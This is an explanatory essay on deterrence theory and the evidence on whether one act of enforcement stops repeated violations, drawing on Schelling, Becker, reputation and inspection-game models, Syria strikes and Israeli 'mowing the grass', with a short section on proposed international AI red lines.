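# Does enforcing a prohibition once stop repeated violations? Deterrence theory, the record, and AI red lines

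## What one act of enforcement can change

In April 2017, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after a sarin attack on civilians. Reported chemical attacks then fell, "but only for a time", according to Brookings' *Can a one-off military strike deter Syria's Assad from using chemical weapons*, published a year later. By then, a chemical attack on the town of Douma had killed more than 40 people, and a second, larger American-led strike followed within days.

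States, regulators and alliances often prohibit something and punish a violation once. Criminologists, economists and military strategists all study whether the violations then stop, but they do not all use the same words for the same things, so this section starts by defining its terms.

### The terms

A red line is a publicly stated limit with a promised response to anyone who crosses it. A government draws one when it announces that it will answer any use of nerve gas with force. Enforcing a red line means penalizing whoever crossed it, for example with a fine, or removing the means of violation, for example by bombing the plant that makes the gas.

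Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more by it than they gain. Compellence means using threats to make an actor stop what they are already doing, or give up what they already hold. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), and illustrated the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across the road deters, because the other driver has to decide whether to collide. A driver who wants a parked car moved has a harder job, because he must drive at it so fast that only the person in it can still prevent the crash. Schelling argued that compelling someone often means continuing the punishment until they act, whereas a deterrent threat can remain unused indefinitely. An air strike that is over in a night therefore suits the demand "do not do this again" much better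 than the demand "give up your stockpile".

Deterrence works either by punishment, which makes the consequences of an act worse for the offender, or by denial, which makes the act unlikely to succeed. A bank uses punishment when it prosecutes robbers and denial when it installs a time-locked vault.

When a court jails a burglar, specific deterrence is the effect on that burglar's later conduct, and general deterrence is the effect on everyone else who might take up burglary. Economists tend to use "deterrence" only for the general effect, which causes some confusion. In *Deterrence*, a review of the research on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin warns that the term "specific deterrence" can mislead, since being punished can also make people offend more. He and his co-authors concluded that prison, compared with non-custodial sanctions, either has no effect on later offending or slightly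 increases it. One effect can also occur without the other, as a punished state may offend again while neighbours that saw the punishment decide not to.

Assurance is the promise that an actor who complies will not be punished anyway. In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot" works as a threat only if the listener also believes that he won't be shot if he stops. Tax offices rely on the same logic when they offer forgiveness to people who pay late. Assurance is easy with deterrence, because each day that the actor stays back and isn't shot confirms it. It is harder with compellence, because someone told to retreat a mile can't know whether he will then be told to retreat another.

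### When a violation pays

The standard account of why anyone breaks a rule comes from another economist, Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that offenders have much the same motives as other people and face different costs and benefits. A person commits an offence if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. In his formula the offender has the gain either way and pays the penalty only if convicted. For an actor who is indifferent to risk and has no better alternative, the formula reduces to a simple condition. The actor violates when

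**gain > chance of punishment × penalty**

As a running example, suppose a violation is worth 10 units to the actor and punishment, if it comes, takes away 40. The break-even chance of punishment is 10 divided by 40, or 0.25. If the actor puts the chance at 0.2, the expected penalty is 8, so the violation leaves it 2 ahead on average. Any estimate above 0.25 deters the actor.

The condition does not spell out the value of the lawful alternative or everything the penalty includes. If lawful behaviour would bring the actor 4 instead of nothing, the violation has to be worth more than 4, and a chance of punishment above 0.15 is already enough to deter. An enforcer can therefore deter violations by improving the lawful alternative, without changing the penalty. The penalty also includes more than the formal sanction. Nagin points out that an arrested person may suffer far more from the censure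 of friends and family and the loss of standing than from the sentence.

In practice, doubling the chance of punishment seems to have a quite different effect from doubling the penalty, even though both raise the expected penalty by the same amount. Becker noted that judges commonly believe the chance of conviction matters more than the severity of the sentence, and showed that in his model this holds only if offenders like risk. Nagin's reading of later research supports the judges, but more specifically it is the chance of getting caught that matters. In one randomised trial he describes, people with overdue court fines paid when the near-certain alternative was a short spell in jail. In Richmond, Virginia, by contrast, the threat of much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect. This evidence is about individuals and courts, and governments may well behave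 differently, but it is a reason to ask how a single punishment changes the chance of the next one before asking how severe it was.

Nagin breaks the chance of punishment into conditional probabilities, such as the probability of apprehension and the probability of conviction given apprehension. For states and companies, the steps are detection (someone notices the violation), attribution (the enforcer can establish who did it) and willingness (the enforcer, knowing who did it, acts). Verification, the means by which others can find out whether an actor is complying, affects detection and often attribution. If the probabilities are 0.8 for detection, 0.75 for attribution and 0.3 for willingness, the chance of punishment is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.3, or 0.18. The expected penalty is then 7.2, which is less than the gain from the violation, even though the enforcer would notice the violation four times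 out of five.

*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960) examines the likelihood that the risk of detection alone will not deter a violator, who must also fear consequences that outweigh the gain. In a 1961 article quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), Ikle complained that the debate put great stress on how to detect violations, although the political and military consequences determine whether the violator comes out ahead. Even with excellent inspectors, the chance of punishment can be well below the break-even level if the enforcer is reluctant to act.

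### Four things that can move

In the running example, the actor violates the prohibition and the enforcer punishes the violation, even though punishment was unlikely. What is different the next time the actor faces the choice?

One act of enforcement may change an actor's means of violating the prohibition. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguished brute force, which takes or destroys what the opponent needs, from coercion, which works on what the opponent expects. Jail meant to confine criminals is judged by how many it holds, while jail meant to frighten people off crime is judged by how few have to go there. An attack on a weapons plant works as brute force for as long as the plant is out of action, whatever its owner believes. Suppose rebuilding costs 4 and nothing else has changed. Each violation still brings the actor 2.8 on average (the gain of 10 less the expected penalty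 of 7.2), so it will not rebuild to commit one more violation, but it will rebuild to commit two, which bring in 5.6. Destroying the means therefore deters an actor that would use them occasionally better than one committed to using them repeatedly.

The actor's belief about the enforcer may also change, and most arguments for a single firm response rest on this. Schelling held that victims comply because they expect more violence, and that the damage already done matters for what it leads them to expect. If the punishment raises the actor's estimate of the enforcer's willingness from 0.3 to 0.5, the chance of punishment rises to 0.30, the expected penalty rises to 12 (0.30 × 40), and the violation is no longer worthwhile. But a weak response can do harm even while it proves that the enforcer is willing to respond, because the actor also learns the size of the penalty. If the actor had feared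 a penalty of 40 and received one of 20, the expected penalty is now only 6 (0.30 × 20), and the actor has more reason to violate than it had before it was punished.

Enforcement can also change how carefully the actor hides. A punishment shows the violator that it was detected and often how, such as which supplier talked or which building the satellites picked up. If the enforcer's willingness stays at the new, higher 0.5 and the penalty at the full 40, but better concealment lowers detection from 0.8 to 0.5, the chance of punishment drops to about 0.19 and the expected penalty to 7.5. The gain from violating then exceeds the expected penalty again.

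Finally, punishment can raise the stakes by making the forbidden thing more valuable, most obviously when it is a weapon and the punishment is an attack. Schelling observed that an enemy who expects to be attacked whatever he does has more reason to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it sooner. If the gain rises from 10 to 15, the break-even chance rises to 0.375, and the improved chance of 0.30 is no longer enough. The stakes can also fall, for instance when the war that made the weapon useful ends.

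All four can shift at once and in opposite directions, which is why the bare fact that someone enforced a limit predicts so little.

### An end, a lull or a displacement

After one act of enforcement, violations may end, or they may fall and later return, which is a lull. The actor may instead shift to violations that are smaller, of another kind, or better hidden, which is displacement.

Both literatures discuss displacement. In Becker's model, the number of offences of one kind can depend on the chance of punishment and the penalties for competing kinds, so punishing one may push offenders towards another. Schelling described a strategic version, which he called salami tactics. A child forbidden to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little, never doing anything different enough from the moment before to justify a scene. Schelling thought that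 most commitments have some threshold below which they do not operate, and that neither side knows exactly where it is. An enforcer who punishes one flagrant violation may show everyone roughly where the threshold is.

A fall in reported violations is the usual evidence that enforcement worked, but it does not show whether the actor committed fewer violations, hid them better, or switched to smaller ones. The number of reports is the number of violations multiplied by the chance of detection. If an actor commits 40 violations a year and outsiders detect 80% of them, there will be 32 reports. A drop to 20 reports after the punishment could mean that the actor cut back to 25 violations with detection still at 80%, or that it still committed 40 but reduced detection to 50%. Smaller violations may also go uncounted if observers record only incidents above a certain size.

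A permanent end to violations looks the same as a lull until the violations resume, so twelve quiet months could be either. Even a permanent end may have little to do with the enforcement, since an actor that has won its war or run out of money stops anyway. Telling the outcomes apart requires a long record of violations, monitoring of related kinds of violation, a separate estimate of how much goes undetected, and some idea of what the actor would have done without the enforcement. Few of the recorded cases include all four.

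### AI red lines, and four answers

In the debate about artificial intelligence, "red line" usually means the prohibition itself, and responses to a crossing are still mostly proposals. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal that the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society organised and launched at the United Nations in September 2025, defines AI red lines as internationally agreed prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. A ban on a use applies to people, such as a government that might hand the decision to launch nuclear weapons to an AI system, while a ban on a behaviour applies to the system, which must not, for example, copy itself without human authorisation. AI companies have added capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in areas such as cyber-attack beyond which a developer promises extra safeguards or a halt.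 Punishment can only work on someone with something to lose, so even a line about a system's behaviour has to be enforced against the developer, the user or the state behind it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviours that lead to an irreversible loss of human control, and that developers should have to show beforehand that their systems will stay within the line. It also calls for each line to be precise enough to test, which would help enforcement because it is hard to punish a crossing without being able to tell whether it happened.

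There are four views on whether enforcing a prohibition once stops repeated violations. The first is that a single credible punishment is enough, because it settles what the violator believes about the enforcer. The second is that violations stop only for a while, and the third is that they continue in smaller or hidden forms. The fourth is that the outcome depends on what the violator has at stake and whether it believes that complying will keep it safe.

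## The view that one credible punishment is enough

On this view, a punishment is evidence that the enforcer will act. A violator who doubted this now expects any further violation to be punished. Others considering the same violation can draw the same conclusion, so the enforcer may never have to repeat the punishment.

Schelling made the best-known argument of this kind, about American promises in the Cold War. He argued that the United States had to react in one place so that Soviet leaders would believe it would react in another, and that this was the main reason for many of its commitments abroad. Looking cowardly to Europeans or Latin Americans would be bad, he wrote, but losing its reputation with Soviet leaders would be far worse, because deterrence depended on what they expected. As an extreme example, he imagined the United States letting the Soviets have California and then going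 to war over Texas. The Soviets could complain of a broken promise, because by giving up California the Americans had practically told them that they could have Texas too.

Schelling also thought that inaction is more damaging when others expected a response. The United States did not use force against the Berlin Wall when it went up, and this inaction hurt it because some people had believed that it ought to act. The wall would have embarrassed the United States less if it had never claimed any rights in East Berlin. A red line creates the same kind of expectation, so an enforcer that draws one has more to lose by letting a violation pass.

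### The chain-store paradox

Punishing someone usually burdens the enforcer, who may be better off letting the violation go once it has happened, and the violator knows this. An enforcer can threaten to punish anyway to protect its reputation, but in the 1970s the economist Reinhard Selten showed that this threat isn't credible if everyone is rational and fully informed.

Selten's example is a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain either starts a price war or shares the market. The chain represents the enforcer, opening a shop is the violation, and the price war is the punishment. The payoffs below use illustrative numbers and follow the version in Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982).

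| In each town | Rival gets | Chain gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Rival enters, chain shares the market | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rival enters, chain starts a price war | −0.5 | −1 |

If there were only one town, the chain would share the market, because 0 is better than −1, so the rival would enter. With twenty towns, every rival still enters and the chain never fights, even though it seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest. In the twentieth town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain shares the market there whatever it did before, and the last rival enters. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't influence the twentieth, so the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

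This result counts against making an example of a violator. Even if the chain had fought every rival so far, the next rival should still expect it to give way. Selten called the result a paradox because he expected sensible, well-informed people to ignore it.

### A small doubt about the enforcer

Kreps and Wilson dropped the assumption that the rivals know what the chain wants. In their model, the rivals think there is a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it would rather fight than share. A strong chain always fights, so a chain that gives way even once reveals that it is weak, and every later rival enters. While many towns remain, a weak chain would lose more by revealing this than by fighting one price war, so it fights too. The rivals can work this out, so they stay out.

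The size of the doubt needed can be found by starting from the end again. A rival gains 0.5 if the chain shares and loses 0.5 if it fights, so it stays out when the chance of a price war is above 0.5. In the last town only a strong chain fights, so the chance that the chain is strong has to be above 0.5. In the town before that, a weak chain may bluff. It does so just often enough that, after a price war, the last rival thinks the chain is strong with probability 0.5. If the chance of a strong chain was p beforehand, the total chance of a price war must then be 2p, and this is above 0.5 once p is above 0.25. Each extra town halves the figure again:

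**rivals stay out if the chance that the chain is strong > 0.5ⁿ, with n towns left**

With ten towns left, the threshold is 1 in 1,024. Rivals will then stay out if they see even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the chain is strong, although it is almost certainly weak.

Kreps and Wilson point out that their result is the same if a single rival gets repeated chances to enter, like a state that might repeatedly violate the same prohibition. Even if every rival knows that the chain is weak, the chain may still fight to protect its reputation if each rival is unsure whether the others know. However, the enforcer has to care about the future. If the chain in the table values profits in the next town at less than a third of profits in this one, even a permanent monopoly isn't worth a price war, and a weak chain gives way at the first challenge. A government that thinks only as far as the next election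 may be in a similar position.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result in a different way and came closer to the claim that one punishment is enough. They assumed that price wars always lose the chain money, but that rivals see a tiny chance that it follows a fixed rule of fighting everyone who enters. If price wars are not too expensive for the chain, one price war against an early rival convinces later rivals that another is certain or nearly so. The threat then deters all rivals except those with such poor alternatives that they would accept a price war, so punishment is rare.

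Milgrom and Roberts also calculated how many rivals might test a chain that always fights. Their limits apply when each rival's best alternative is worth at least three-quarters of what it would earn by entering unopposed, with the payoff in a price war counted as zero. If rivals initially see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain will always fight, at most four will test it. If they see a one-in-a-million chance, at most nine will. The theory therefore gives stronger support to the claim that a few punishments are enough than to the claim that one is.

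Both models assume that some enforcers really are disposed to punish. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, asked where that disposition comes from. In their model, a tough chain chooses at the start which rivals it will fight and can't change its plan later, but there is a small chance that the rivals misread the plan. In the last town where the tough chain plans to fight, a weak chain would give way because it has nothing left to protect. The rival there can't tell from earlier fights which kind of chain it faces, because a weak chain would have copied the tough one until then, so the rival enters. A price war in that town would lose the tough chain money without deterring anyone, so the chain does better to drop that fight from its plan. The same argument removes every earlier fight, which restores Selten's result in full.

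Adolph and Wolfstetter did not allow plans that leave the decision to chance, and they note that allowing them might change the result. But their objection still matters for governments that try to commit themselves. If violators may misread the commitment, announcing an automatic response is a poor substitute for actually wanting to respond.

### What one punishment teaches the violator

The running example shows how the belief changes. A violation is still worth 10 to the actor and the penalty is still 40, but the actor now thinks there is a 0.05 chance that the enforcer is resolute, meaning it always punishes. If it isn't resolute, it punishes with probability 0.1. For now, assume that the enforcer sees every violation and knows who committed it.

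The chance of punishment is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, and the expected penalty is 5.8. The actor therefore violates the prohibition, and the enforcer punishes the violation.

After this punishment, the actor should put the chance that the enforcer is resolute at about 34%. Of 1,000 enforcers like this one, 50 would be resolute, and all 50 would punish the violation. So would 95 of the other 950, which means that 50 of the 145 that punish would be resolute. The chance of punishment next time is therefore 0.34 × 1 + 0.66 × 0.1, or about 0.41, and the expected penalty is about 16.4. The actor still thinks that the enforcer is probably irresolute, but the expected penalty now exceeds the gain from violating.

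| | Belief that the enforcer is resolute | Expected penalty | Does a gain of 10 justify violating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any punishment | 0.05 | 5.8 | Yes |
| After one punishment | 0.34 | 16.4 | No |
| After a later violation that the enforcer sees and ignores | 0 | 4 | Yes |

A resolute enforcer always punishes, so an enforcer that sees a violation and ignores it can't be resolute. The expected penalty then falls to 4, lower than before the first punishment. A reputation for resoluteness is much easier to lose than to gain, which is why supporters of this view worry so much about exceptions.

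One punishment is enough here partly because the actor already thought it likely enough that the enforcer was resolute. Violating stops being worthwhile once the actor puts that probability above one in six. If the actor had started at 0.01, one punishment would have raised the probability only to 0.09 and the expected penalty to about 7.3. The actor would then have violated again, and a second punishment would have raised the probability to about 0.5.

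An easy and popular strike also does less for an enforcer's reputation than one that was clearly hard to order, because it is less surprising. In the example, an irresolute enforcer rarely punishes, so a punishment is strong evidence of resolve. If the violation were so shocking, or the response so easy, that all 1,000 enforcers would have punished it, the belief would stay at 0.05 and the expected penalty for an ordinary violation would still be 5.8.

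The irresolute enforcer in the example punishes now and then without thinking about its reputation, whereas the weak chain in Kreps and Wilson's model fights early rivals on purpose to look strong. Rivals learn nothing from a price war at that stage, since both weak and strong chains would have fought. They stay out because they know that even a weak chain would lose too much by giving way. A punishment can therefore support deterrence without changing anyone's opinion of the enforcer, as long as everyone can see that its reputation is still worth defending.

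### Do challengers pick on states that backed down?

*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) is the most direct statistical test of these ideas for states. It responds to political scientists such as Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press, who doubt that a state's past behaviour has much effect on what its opponents expect.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo define resolve as how far a state will risk war to get what it wants. They argue that critics have looked for the effects of reputation at the wrong time, during crises, when leaders concentrate on new information, such as troop movements, and rarely mention what the other side did years before. By then, past behaviour has already shaped leaders' view of the other side's resolve, and that view influences whether they start a crisis at all.

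Their main example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, wrongly concluded from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain made deals over its colonies and would not use force. A historian who studied only the weeks after the invasion would miss this reasoning, because the Argentine leaders had done it beforehand.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested whether a state's conduct in past disputes predicts new ones. They found a strong relationship, contrary to the critics' view, which implies that states that had recently backed down would face no more challenges than others. The relationship held when they changed how they measured and modelled it. It also held for good reputations as well as bad ones, for states that had only watched the earlier dispute, and after changes of leader. It was weaker when the past and new disputes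 concerned different kinds of issue. Yarhi-Milo later wrote in *Credibility Trap* (Foreign Affairs, 2024) that a country that backed down in a crisis was more than twice as likely to be challenged within the next year.

That is a large relative effect, but the absolute risk can still be low. If 3 in 100 states would normally face a challenge in a given year, doubling the risk raises that to 6 in 100, and most states that back down still go unchallenged that year. The comparison is also observational. A government that backs down may be weak or divided in ways that would attract challengers anyway, and statistical controls can only remove the differences that researchers measure. Most importantly for red lines, the study compares states that stood firm in disputes with states that backed down. Standing firm isn't the same as punishing a violation after it has happened, so the result is better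 evidence that reputation matters in general than that any particular strike or sanction will deter.

Earlier studies that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo review have more mixed results. Paul Huth and his co-authors repeatedly found that states that were conciliatory in a crisis fared worse later with the same opponent, but they often found that bullying had disadvantages too. Joe Clare and Vesna Danilovic found that, among long-standing rivals, a country that backed down in one crisis is more likely to start a later dispute. In 1975, for example, the Ford administration responded aggressively when Cambodia seized the American container ship Mayaguez, to show resolve after Vietnam. This finding fits poorly with the 1982 models, in which an enforcer that gives way once permanently loses its reputation for toughness. A violator that sees one lapse and expects no further enforcement may instead face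 an enforcer that is keen to repair its reputation.

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of reputation from everything else that differs between states. Tingley and Walter had people play a simple version of the chain-store game. Players who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge. Defenders facing four possible challengers were as likely to invest in a tough reputation, at least early on, as defenders facing eight. Milgrom and Roberts's model implies that a reputation is worth more the more chances there are to use it, so people seem readier to build one than the theory predicts. But governments often lack the clear rule and visible history that the players had.

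Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo similarly note in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, that within states, governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges than governments that hold firm. A critic replied there that a state's record probably influences potential adversaries, but that the evidence on compellence does not support the popular conclusion that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. On that reading, a reputation could help with deterrence but do much less for compellence.

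In *Dovish Reputation Theory*, the political scientist Joshua Schwartz challenges the assumption that fighting always protects a state's reputation for resolve, and argues that fighting to demonstrate resolve can backfire. This could happen if a long and costly war left the public unwilling to support another. An opponent would then learn that the state had been resolute but was unlikely to be so again.

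### What the view needs in order to hold

The enforcer has to see violations and know who committed them. Suppose the chance of detection is 0.8 and the chance of attribution is 0.75, as in the earlier version of the running example, so the enforcer can identify the violator 60% of the time. One punishment still raises the actor's belief in a resolute enforcer to 0.34. But the expected penalty is now 60% of 16.4, or about 9.8, which is just below the gain of 10, so the actor violates anyway.

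Poor detection does preserve some of the enforcer's reputation. If a later violation goes unpunished, the actor can't tell whether the enforcer ignored it or missed it, so its belief falls to about 0.18 instead of zero, which is still too low to deter the actor.

The penalty also has to outweigh the gain. If a violation is worth 45 to the actor, a penalty of 40 won't deter it even if punishment is certain. Kreps and Wilson studied a version of their game in which the chain can't be sure whether its rival is this kind of actor, one that gains from entering even if the chain fights. A rival that would prefer to avoid a price war may then keep entering to look determined, while a weak chain keeps fighting for the same reason, until one of them gives in. The first punishment may only be the start of a series, because the violator also has a reputation to protect.

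Finally, the enforcer must still be as willing to punish when the next opportunity for a violation comes. What the actor learned about one president may say little about the next, although Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that reputations survive changes of leader. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, among others, think that reputations attach to leaders as well as to countries, which would mean that an election can remove part of a punishment's deterrent effect. Resolve may also vary by issue, so a government that punished one use of nerve gas has shown less about how it would respond to a secret enrichment plant. Even if the government and the issue stay the same, the actor's belief that it would be punished again may fade over time.

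## The view that one punishment buys only a lull

Supporters of this view agree that a punishment changes what the violator expects, but they think the change wears off. The enforcer then has to punish again from time to time for as long as it wants the prohibition to hold.

### Initial and residual deterrence

The criminologist Lawrence Sherman introduced the usual terms in a 1990 review of police crackdowns. In a crackdown, the police suddenly concentrate officers or arrests on one offence, such as drunk driving, or on one place, such as a street where dealers sell drugs. Initial deterrence is the fall in offending while the crackdown lasts. Residual deterrence is the part of that fall that continues after the crackdown ends.

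Sherman found that most crackdowns worked at first but that the effect usually faded, sometimes while the extra police were still there. He thought offenders overestimate the risk at the start, then learn from experience that many people still get away with it. Once the police leave, offenders stay away only until they realise it is safe to return. He therefore suggested short crackdowns that keep moving between targets, so that the police benefit from residual deterrence in places the extra officers have left.

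This advice relies on offenders not knowing exactly when a crackdown has ended. When a government fires missiles for one night, everyone knows that the strike is over, so any remaining deterrence has to come from the belief that the government would strike again.

### How the belief wears off

In the running example, one punishment raised the actor's belief that the enforcer is resolute from 0.05 to 0.34, and only a violation that the enforcer saw and ignored could lower it. Now suppose that in each period, which might be a year, there is a 0.2 chance that the enforcer is replaced or loses interest. If that happens, the chance that the enforcer is resolute goes back to the original 0.05. The actor's belief in the next period is therefore

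**0.8 × current belief + 0.2 × 0.05**

| Periods since the punishment | Belief that the enforcer is resolute | Expected penalty | Does a gain of 10 justify violating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 14.3 | No |
| 2 | 0.24 | 12.6 | No |
| 3 | 0.20 | 11.2 | No |
| 4 | 0.17 | 10.1 | No |
| 5 | 0.15 | 9.3 | Yes |

The actor is deterred for four periods and violates in the fifth. During those four periods, the enforcer has no violation to punish, and so no chance to show that it is still resolute.

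If the enforcer punishes the new violation too, the belief rises to about 0.63, because this time it started from 0.15 instead of 0.05. The second lull lasts seven periods. Every later lull is the same length, because the actor always waits until the belief has fallen just below one in six, so each punishment starts from roughly the same level of belief. Punishments after the second therefore do little to lengthen the lull. Making the enforcer more stable helps more, since the first lull lasts eight periods instead of four if the chance of replacement or lost interest is 0.1 instead of 0.2. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's finding that reputations survive changes of leader suggests that real beliefs may fade more slowly than governments change.

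### The inspection game

Violations can recur even if nobody forgets anything, because inspections take resources. Suppose an inspector spends 1 on each inspection and gains 5 from catching a violation, for instance in fines or public credit. The actor still gains 10 from violating and loses 40 if caught.

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Actor violates | Actor −30, inspector 4 | Actor 10, inspector 0 |
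| Actor complies | Actor 0, inspector −1 | Actor 0, inspector 0 |

None of the four outcomes is stable. If the actor always violated, the inspector would always inspect. The actor would then comply, the inspector would stop paying for inspections that found nothing, and the actor would start violating again. In equilibrium both must be unpredictable, each violating or inspecting just often enough that the other has no reason to change.

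The inspector breaks even on an inspection when 5 × the violation rate = 1, so the actor violates 20% of the time. The actor still breaks even when the chance of punishment is 0.25, so the inspector inspects 25% of the time.

The penalty affects only the inspection rate. If the penalty doubles to 80, the inspector needs to inspect only 12.5% of the time, and the actor still violates 20% of the time. Tsebelis (1989) drew out this result in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* and called the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". The chance of rain doesn't depend on whether someone takes an umbrella, but police may patrol less if fewer drivers speed. Reducing violations in this game requires changing the inspector's incentives. Either halving the cost of an inspection or doubling the reward for a catch would cut the violation rate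 to 10%.

In the game, chance alone can also produce what looks like a lull. If the actor has a one-in-five chance of violating the prohibition in each period, the four periods after a punishment will all be quiet 41% of the time, even if the punishment had no effect.

Bianco and Ordeshook attacked parts of this argument in an exchange with Tsebelis, *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (1990). Bianco thought the players in the model should meet repeatedly, and Ordeshook objected to having only two players. Repetition matters most here, because an inspector that expects to face the same actor again might inspect at a loss now to build a reputation, as the chain store does when it starts a price war. The result also depends on inspectors inspecting less when they find few violations. An agency that must carry out a fixed number of inspections each year can't do that,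 so a higher penalty could deter the people it inspects.

### Committing to inspect

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, had already described a solution. The inspector can announce in advance how often it will inspect at random. The other player has already promised to comply, so it can't respond by threatening to break that promise.

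If the inspector in the example commits to inspecting 26% of the time, the expected penalty is 10.4 and the actor always complies. In practice some actors would gain more than 10 and still violate, but a rate just above 25% would deter almost all violations by actors like this one. The inspector inspects hardly more often than before, but no longer cuts back when the actor behaves. The inspections cost 0.26 per period on average and prevent a violation in one period out of five, so the commitment is worthwhile if each violation harms the inspector by more than 1.3.

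Inspection theory began with arms control, and *Inspection games*, a survey of the field by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), concludes that this kind of leadership applies to it naturally. But governments find it hard to commit in this way, because an inspectorate that deters everyone never catches anyone. Each visit costs money and finds no violations, which makes the inspectorate an obvious target for budget cuts.

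Outsiders also can't easily check whether the inspector is keeping to its announced rate. Over 20 periods, an inspector that inspects 26% of the time makes about five visits, and one that has quietly cut back to 20% makes four. Nobody could reliably tell the two inspectors apart, so the actor has good reason to doubt the announced rate. And an inspector with a fixed number of visits can deter violations only while it has visits left.

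Military punishment raises further problems. A president could hardly announce that the air force will respond to a random quarter of chemical attacks, and would struggle to explain why the other victims did not merit a response. A promise to respond to every attack is easier to justify, but keeping it depends on allies, legislatures and other crises at the time.

### Punishment when nobody cheats

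In the inspection game, an inspection always reveals the truth, but real evidence is often ambiguous, and an enforcer may punish someone who complied. *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a book chapter on inspection theory, notes that both sides want to avoid false alarms. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) found in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that, under what they call reasonable assumptions, an inspector that announces its procedures can still induce compliance when false alarms are possible.

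The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) that false alarms can lead to repeated punishment even if nobody ever cheats. They studied a cartel whose members agree to produce less to keep prices high. Members can't see how much the others produce, only the market price, which falls if someone cheats but also if demand is weak. They therefore agree that whenever the price drops below a certain level, they will all produce more for a fixed time, which lowers everyone's profits, and then go back to cooperating.

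If the punishment is harsh enough, no member gains by cheating, so weak demand causes every price war. The members can work this out, but they still have to fight the price war. If they excused low prices because everyone was probably innocent, cheating would become profitable.

The same thing can happen in a version of the running example. Suppose the enforcer sees only a signal, which looks suspicious in 10% of periods if the actor complies and in 60% if it violates. The enforcer imposes the penalty of 40 whenever the signal looks suspicious. The expected penalty per period is then 4 if the actor complies (0.1 × 40) and 24 if it violates (0.6 × 40). A violation brings in 10 but adds 20 to the expected penalty, so the actor always complies, but the enforcer still punishes it in one period out of ten on average.

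A series of punishments is therefore weak evidence that violations resumed, unless there is separate proof of them. Better verification would help both sides, because an enforcer with fewer false alarms could deter the actor just as well while punishing it less.

### Mowing the grass

Traditional deterrence theory treats the use of force as a sign that deterrence has failed. According to a review on H-Diplo, a scholarly forum, Israeli military planners began claiming in the 1990s that they had developed another type of deterrence, which they called "deterrence operations". These operations used limited force against Hezbollah in Lebanon and Hamas in Gaza, because the planners thought a decisive victory would require too great a sacrifice.

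Doron Almog, an Israeli major general, argued for a similar idea in *Cumulative Deterrence and the War on Terrorism* (2004), an article in Parameters, the US Army War College's journal. In cumulative deterrence, the state answers each attack and also makes attacks less likely to succeed. No single response is supposed to be enough, but over many rounds the opponent should learn that it can't win, and eventually lower its aims or give up. This is more optimistic than the running example, in which the lulls soon stop getting longer. It could still be right if the opponent is learning about its own weakness, which remains even when the state's government changes.

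Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir expect less from force in *Mowing the Grass* (2013), published by the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank. They assume that Israel's conflict with hostile armed groups is intractable and that force can't achieve Israel's political goals. Israel therefore holds back for a long time and then strikes hard, mainly to destroy weapons and other capabilities, and hopes to gain a period of quiet. In the center's *Mowing the Grass in Gaza*, written during the 2014 war, they thought it unlikely that Israel could remove Hamas from Palestinian society. By their standard, renewed rocket fire a few years later isn't a failure if the quiet justified the operation.

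Kirchofer (2017), in *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial*, similarly treats Israel's record as a relative success at managing conflict and thinks it may help create the conditions for a political settlement. The lawn metaphor also spread beyond Israel. Phillips (2018), in *Trump's Second Missile Strike Against Syria's Chemical Weapons Both Appropriate and Necessary*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, applied it to the strikes on Syria and expected them to work only for a time.

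Gibilisco (2023), in *Mowing the grass*, used a game to explain why an armed group might rebuild weapons it expects to lose again. The group builds up its capacity while a government decides whether to attack. Both have reasons to keep the other guessing, as in the inspection game, and this is enough to produce cycles of attack and quiet even if neither side wants revenge or doubts the other's resolve. Gibilisco then fitted the model to data on rockets fired from Gaza. In the fitted model, changing the government's incentives made comparatively little difference to the long-term conflict. Changing the group's incentives to build capacity led either to more attacks by a well-armed group or to more attacks by the government. If he is right, a lull can end even when both sides remember the last round.

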